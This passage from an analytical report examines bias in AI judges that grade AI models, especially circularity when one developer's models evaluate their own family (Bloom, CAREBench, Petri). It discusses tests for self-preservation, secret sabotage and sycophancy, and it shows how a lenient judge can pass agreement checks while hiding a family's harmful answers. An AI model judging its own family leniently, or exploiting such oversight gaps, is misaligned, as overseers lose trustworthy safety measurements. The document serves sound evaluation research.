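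Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer may not remove the bias, because a judge may still respond to the answer's style, format or reasoning. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. Evaluators could rewrite all answers in a uniform style before grading, but this might change how harmful an answer is, and the HarmBench classifier missed many more harmful answers once a model had rewritten them as stories. Panels of judges from several families reduced the bias in Pombal and colleagues' tests but did not remove it.

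### Possible causes

Judges may favour answers from their own family because the wording is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and related models tend to assign high probabilities to the same text. Awuni and colleagues measured these probabilities for the first 400 characters of each answer. Judges gave tokens a typical probability of about 0.50 in answers from their own family, compared with 0.25 in answers from other families. When the researchers added this difference to their regression, the family coefficient fell by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116, so a family match raised the odds of support by 12 per cent instead of 35.

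This doesn't prove that familiar wording causes 61 per cent of family preference, because shared training could separately make an answer more probable and more appealing to the judge. Awuni and colleagues suggest an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. Similarity of style, measured by a separate model that compares texts, did not predict support, so any effect of familiarity seems to depend on something more specific than general resemblance.

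Shared training data is another possible explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. LLaVA-NeXT, one of the successors that LLaVA-1.5 favoured, reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image and language parts. Koyama and colleagues think this overlap explains the preference. They can't test this on commercial models such as GPT-4o, because the developers don't disclose the training data.

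Judges may also favour models that make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models with a statistic in the same form as Cohen's kappa. Its chance term is how often two models would choose the same option if their errors were unrelated. On questions with four options, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on about 81 per cent of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is 0.46. The full version of the statistic also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

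Nine judges then decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered difficult exam questions correctly. Qwen2.5-72B marked the small Qwen2.5-7B right on 71 per cent of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67 per cent. Their true scores on a multiple-choice version of the test were 41 and 51 per cent, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order.

Across all models, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Accurate models are also more similar to accurate judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, which left correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. If a judge mistakes a wrong answer for the right one, it will mark that answer correct whichever model gives it, and related models are more likely to give it. A judge can therefore favour related models without preferring familiar text. This may also explain some of the results on code, since a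 model that misreads a problem when writing a program could misread it again when judging one.

These explanations overlap because shared training data can produce both familiar wording and similar mistakes, but the two problems need different remedies. Rewriting answers might make their wording less familiar, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge and the target model share.

### From quality to safety

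None of the estimates above measures whether a judge favours its own family when it labels harm. Spiliopoulou and colleagues excluded potentially harmful prompts from their main data. In a smaller analysis of an older dataset, they found self-preference in GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 and family preference in GPT-4. Harmlessness was one of the five criteria in that analysis, but they report no separate estimate for it. On HealthBench, criteria about emergency referrals were among the most prone to self-preference, as were criteria that describe a fault instead of a merit. Harm labels also describe faults, which is some reason to expect self-preference in them too.

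The direct tests on safety have found no family preference, but the tests are weak. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite re-judge the counselling replies that GPT-4o-mini had labelled. They reasoned that self-preference would raise the two judges' agreement on OpenAI's models, but agreement was 60 per cent on GPT-3.5's replies and 62 per cent on Gemini 2.5's. This reasoning seems mistaken, because agreement would fall if GPT-4o-mini failed to flag harmful GPT-3.5 replies that Gemini flagged. Comparing how often each judge flags each family's replies would be a better test. *CAREBench* (2026), on child safety, also reports no strong sign that judges give their own families lower failure rates.

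*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, argues that using a model to grade safety-filtered versions of itself or its close relatives creates a conflict of interest. This is plausible because related models may make similar mistakes. For example, a developer may train all its models on the same policy about what counts as harmful. If the policy is too lenient on some topic, the target model will give harmful answers that the judge then passes, which lowers the family's measured rate of harm.

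However, family preference may be smaller in safety judgements than in the quality studies. Safety judges usually label one answer at a time, and Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference in that format than when judges compared two answers. Many answers in a safety evaluation are also plain refusals, which leave little room for favouritism. The quality studies are therefore a good reason to test safety judges for family preference, but the effect sizes they report don't apply to safety judgements.

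Evaluators could run that test by applying Pombal and colleagues' ratio to answers that people have labelled harmful. The ratio would then compare the share of harmful answers that a judge misses from its own family with the share it misses from others. The main obstacle is the cost of human labelling, because researchers would need about 690 harmful answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 15 and 10 per cent. They should also run unrelated judges on the same answers to check whether the family's harmful answers are harder to recognise, but this requires no further human labels.

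## Bloom and CAREBench: circularity when a model family grades itself

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released an open-source tool called Bloom in December 2025. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and Bloom measures how often a language model shows it. In the published results, one Claude model wrote the tests, ran them and graded the transcripts, and several of the models it graded were also Claude models.

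*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into four automated stages. First, a model reads the researcher's description of a behaviour and works out what to measure. It then invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Next, it acts out each scenario with the target model, playing the user and supplying the results of any tools the target calls. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

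The researchers tested 16 models on four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out secret sabotage when told to, self-preservation, and favouring themselves when asked to judge neutrally. Each model had three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage. Anthropic reports that the Claude models scored lowest overall. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0 per cent on delusions and sabotage and 10 per cent on self-preservation. But Opus 4.1 gave itself 85 per cent on self-preservation, about as bad as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 87, so it was not lenient with itself on every behaviour.

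The fourth test looks the most circular, because a Claude model decides whether Claude models favour themselves, but the circularity may matter less than it seems. The target has to pick the best of several texts, one of them supposedly its own, and the researchers told Opus 4.1 which model it was testing. Opus 4.5 scored 43 per cent, and most GPT models scored between 53 and 61. In a closer study of four Claude models, Gupta and colleagues counted any choice of the target's own text, whatever reason the target gave. That rule leaves a judge little room for leniency, and a simple program could apply it.

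### What 40 transcripts can establish

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. The intervals in the table come from Fisher's method, which converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the results back. These are rank correlations, so the true intervals are slightly wider.

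| Judge | Spearman correlation with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.18 to 0.68 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.51 |

Opus 4.1 was probably better at this task than GPT-5, but the comparison is uneven. Gupta and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which likely helped those two models.

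They also picked transcripts from across the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. If the 40 human scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, a correlation of 0.86 would mean the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. In an evaluation where most transcripts are harmless and the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, errors of the same size would lower the correlation to 0.66.

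The more serious gap is that a single correlation for all 40 transcripts can't show whether the judge treats Claude transcripts differently from others. Suppose half the transcripts come from Claude models, true scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10 in both halves, and the judge scores every Claude transcript one point too low and makes no other errors. Its scores would still have a correlation above 0.98 with human scores, but the share of Claude transcripts that reach the cut-off of 7 would fall from 40 to 30 per cent, while the share for other models would stay at 40 per cent.

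### Three forms of circularity

A check is circular if it relies on the thing it is supposed to check. This can happen in at least three ways when a model helps to certify other models in its family, even if it doesn't recognise them or prefer their style.

The judge may share the target's blind spots, for example because the developer trained both on the same overly lenient policy. The flaw that the evaluation was meant to find then lowers the measured rate of harm.

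Anthropic's correlations suggest that Claude judges do share errors. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 correlated with people at 0.856 and 0.747, and with each other at 0.852. If the human scores were the only thing connecting them, their correlation with each other should be about 0.856 × 0.747 = 0.64. The part of their scores that the human scores don't explain has a correlation of

(0.852 − 0.64) / √((1 − 0.856²)(1 − 0.747²)) = 0.62.

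So when one judge scored a transcript higher than people did, the other usually did too. With 40 transcripts, this figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, and some of the apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the human scores. It also doesn't show whether judges from different developers share fewer errors.

Circularity can also enter through training. If a developer trains the target to avoid answers that a judge flags, harmful answers that the judge misses can remain. For example, a model might give 100 harmful answers in 1,000, of which the judge catches 90. If training removes 81 of those 90 and none of the 10 that the judge misses, 19 harmful answers remain, and the judge catches 9 of them. The measured rate falls to 0.9 per cent, but the true rate is 1.9 per cent. The judge's recall falls from 90 to 47 per cent even though the judge hasn't changed, so a recall figure measured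 before the training would now be too high.

A close relative of the training judge would probably miss many of the same answers, so switching to a newer model from the same developer may not help. Shared training data can also bias a judge. Kantamneni (2026), in *Same-family LLM judge bias is real*, summarises research on "preference leakage", which found that judges prefer models that share their training distribution. This preference appeared when one model descended from the other or when both belonged to the same family.

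In the third form, the human labels depend on a model. This happens when people see the judge's verdict before giving their own, recheck only the answers where they disagreed with it, or read only answers that a judge has flagged.

### How a judge can pass and still mislead

Suppose two models each give 100 harmful answers in 1,000. The judge never flags a harmless answer, and it catches all 100 harmful answers from one model but only 75 from the other, which belongs to the judge's own model family.

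| | Unrelated model | Judge's relative | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Answers flagged | 100 | 75 | 175 |
| Raw agreement | 1.00 | 0.975 | 0.99 |
| Cohen's κ | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Measured rate of harm | 10% | 7.5% | 8.75% |

The judge passes the 0.9 threshold on both raw agreement and κ, yet the model from its own family appears a quarter safer than an equally harmful model. With 33 misses instead of 25, the related model would appear a third safer, and the pooled κ would still be 0.90.

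Adding more target models makes the problem harder to see. In an evaluation of 16 target models, a judge could miss every harmful answer from one model, making it appear perfectly safe, and still have a pooled κ of 0.96 if it made no other mistakes.

A small check could also easily miss the bias. If people labelled 100 flagged and 100 passed answers from the two models in the table, they would expect to find only one or two misses, and about a quarter of such checks would find none.

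Evaluators therefore have to report agreement separately for each target family. In this example, κ for the relative alone is 0.84, which fails the threshold. The two error rates are more informative than κ, because false alarms can create the same false impression. Suppose both models give 10 harmful answers in 1,000 and the judge catches them all, but it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the unrelated model's safe answers and none of its relative's. The unrelated model then appears twice as harmful as the relative, even though pooled raw agreement is 0.995.

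Detecting a gap as large as the one in the table takes fairly little human labelling. If the judge's recall is 1.00 for one family and 0.75 for another, people need to label about 30 harmful answers from each to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. If 10 per cent of answers are harmful, they would have to read about 300 randomly chosen answers per family to find that many. They would have to read many more to detect a smaller gap.

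Evaluators who know a judge's error rates on a particular target model can adjust the standard that model has to meet. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures the judge's recall and false-alarm rate on the target's own labelled outputs, then converts the highest acceptable failure rate into a limit on the share of answers flagged, using the same formula that turns a true rate into an observed one. If a developer will accept harmful answers 10 per cent of the time, the limit is 10 per cent for the unrelated model but 7.5 per cent for the judge's relative. Uncertainty in either error rate makes the limit uncertain too, so a developer with few labels needs to leave a margin.

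### CAREBench's panel of three developers' models

*CAREBench*, the child-safety benchmark, uses judges from three developers and tests them for favouritism. Its 500 prompts cover 12 kinds of risk. Some imitate a child who is becoming dependent on a chatbot, and others imitate someone who wants help to deceive or exploit a child. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each score a response from 1 (safe) to 5, and the benchmark combines the scores:

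s = 0.70 × Opus + 0.25 × GPT + 0.05 × Gemini.

A response is unacceptable if s is at least 1.7. The researchers chose these weights and the cut-off because they gave the best agreement with people, mainly a panel of 30 parents. The panel of models reached κ = 0.55 with the parents' labels. When a second parent relabelled the responses to 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed at κ = 0.52. Both figures are far below 0.9, and the models' figure may be slightly too high because the researchers seem to have picked the weights using the same labels.

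Although the panel includes judges from different model families, Opus has the most influence on its verdicts. Opus can fail any response alone by giving it 2 or more, because s is then at least 1.7 even if the other two judges both give it 1. If Opus gives a response 1, the other two can fail it only if GPT-5.4 gives at least 4, or if GPT-5.4 gives 3 and Gemini gives 5. The two Claude models also had the lowest failure rates, at 2.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 7.0 per cent for Opus 4.6, while the other five models ranged from 21.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.4.

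The researchers recalculated the failure rates with equal weights, without Opus, and with each judge alone. Opus 4.6 still failed relatively rarely and GPT-5.4 failed often under every set of weights. The comparisons between models changed no more than they did between repeated runs, except when Gemini was the only judge. Gemini was also the least stable of the three judges and agreed least with people.

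The researchers saw no strong sign of family preference in these comparisons, but the comparisons are a weak test, because a judge can be lenient with a model from its own family and still rank it last if the model is bad enough. A regression in the paper's appendix, which separates the strictness of each judge from the quality of each model, did find leniency. In 7,489 verdicts by single judges, the coefficient for judging one's own family was −0.350, so the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30 per cent lower. A response with a 30 per cent chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have a 23 per cent chance under a judge from the same family as the model that wrote it.

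This is direct evidence of favouritism in safety verdicts, though it has limits. The estimate rests on three pairings, and in each a judge seems to have graded its own responses, so it measures self-preference more than preference for other models in the same family. Each prompt also appears in the data up to 15 times, which may make the result look more certain than it is. The regression compares judges with one another, not with human raters, so the own-family judge could be right. The researchers have human labels for 1,021 responses and could settle this by reporting each judge's misses separately for each target model.

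The leniency is too small to change the main ranking. Even if the panel were as lenient as Opus, correcting for it would raise Opus 4.6's failure rate from 7.0 per cent to just under 10, still less than half of GPT-5.5's. But leniency of this size could easily reverse the order of two models with rates of 7 and 9 per cent.

### In defence of same-family judges

A developer's own model may be the most accurate judge available, so replacing it can make the grading less accurate. CAREBench's κ fell from 0.55 to 0.50 when its three judges had equal weight. In Bloom's check, GPT-5 was less accurate and less consistent than Opus 4.1. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably. Consistency is a weaker reason to choose a judge than accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake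 every time.

The choice between a more accurate judge and a more independent one depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose a judge detects 95 per cent of harmful answers from other families and 90 per cent from its own, while an outside judge detects 60 per cent from every family. If a model from the first judge's family and a model from another family both give harmful answers 10 per cent of the time, their measured rates are 9.0 and 9.5 per cent with the first judge, and 6.0 per cent for both with the outside judge. The first judge is far better for estimating how harmful each model is, but the outside judge is better for deciding which is safer, although its lower recall makes small differences harder to detect.

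Judges from other families are not independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded answers it examined. Classifiers from different developers were also often unanimously wrong in the audit of HarmBench requests. Using a judge from another family removes errors specific to one family, but not errors that most current models share.

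A judge can also seem to favour its own model family just because that family's records contain more faults that are hard to spot. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested whether judges could spot faults that researchers had inserted into records of medical decisions. The judges seemed to favour records from their own model family, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the type of fault.

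When a judge comes from the same model family as its target, its unfavourable verdicts are more convincing than its favourable ones. *SpecEval* (2025) proposes as a minimum standard that a developer's models should follow its published rules according to the developer's own judge. If a model fails this test, the developer can't easily dismiss the judge as biased or uninformed. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the model and the judge may misread the rules in the same way. By this reasoning, the 85 per cent that Opus 4.1 gave itself on self-preservation is more credible than the 0 per cent it gave Opus 4.5 on sabotage.

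Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that Bloom catches misbehaviour by Claude models. They instructed Claude models to adopt ten odd habits, such as flattery, and hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom separated nine of the ten altered models from the originals. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already did about as often. But the judge had a description of each habit. The experiment doesn't test whether Bloom catches behaviour that no model in the judge's family recognises as harmful.

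### What developers do about it

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, which reports the model's abilities and risks. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of one such card, thezvi objects that most of it consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic's main behavioural test follows a similar pattern to Bloom. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, an investigator model holds 2,300 sessions with each new model, and a separate judge model scores them on about 30 dimensions. The judge is not independent if it comes from the same family as the model it scores. The same objection applies to a new section in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, in which Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment.

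Anthropic has also tested its judges for self-preference. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and measured how much this raised their ratings. The effect was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for Haiku 4.5. This is reassuring about bias from knowing the author's name, but the experiment did not test for shared blind spots, which bias ratings just as much when the judge doesn't know who wrote the transcript. Ansari and colleagues likewise found that hiding names did not reduce self-preference in medical rankings.

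More recent tools divide the testing and scoring among models from different developers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes one that explores a model's behaviour more broadly than Bloom does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran 181 scenarios with every target model, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, which were about equal.

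Using two models to run the conversations is as important as using three to grade them, because a judge can't detect behaviour that the conversation never brings out. When Gupta and colleagues changed the model that acted out Bloom's scenarios but kept Opus 4.1 as judge, the results changed substantially. One altered model, which became steadily more cheerful during a conversation, scored only about 1 point above the original when GPT-5 ran the scenarios, compared with about 6 points when other models did.

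Averaging the verdicts of three judges reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. If the Claude, Gemini and GPT judges each score their own family 0.06 too low on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, each family's average is 0.02 too low. Comparisons among the three families are still fair because they all have the same advantage, but a Grok model is at a disadvantage because no judge comes from its family.

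An evaluator could instead exclude each judge from grading its own family, but then different targets would have different judges, some stricter than others. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok and Gemini missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. With the exclusion, the stricter ChatGPT would grade a Gemini model, and the more lenient Gemini would grade a GPT model. The Gemini model could look worse just because of this difference in judges. Evaluators can avoid this by having every judge grade every target and then estimating strictness and favouritism together, as the CAREBench regression does.

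Developers can also evaluate one another's models. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude-based agent hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models, then assessed the results through Claude-written summaries and its staff's own reading. It reported some concern about misuse and sycophancy for every model except OpenAI's o3, so a Claude-based audit can evidently produce results that favour a competitor. But because Claude supplied both the agent and the summaries, a comparison with Claude models would be more convincing if another developer's tools ranked the models in the same order.

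Outside testers are more independent if they use their own graders. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the underlying model before its release. An outside team that runs the developer's judge on the developer's transcripts would repeat the judge's errors. To find errors that the model family shares, the team needs people to label a random sample of the target model's answers, including answers that every judge has passed.
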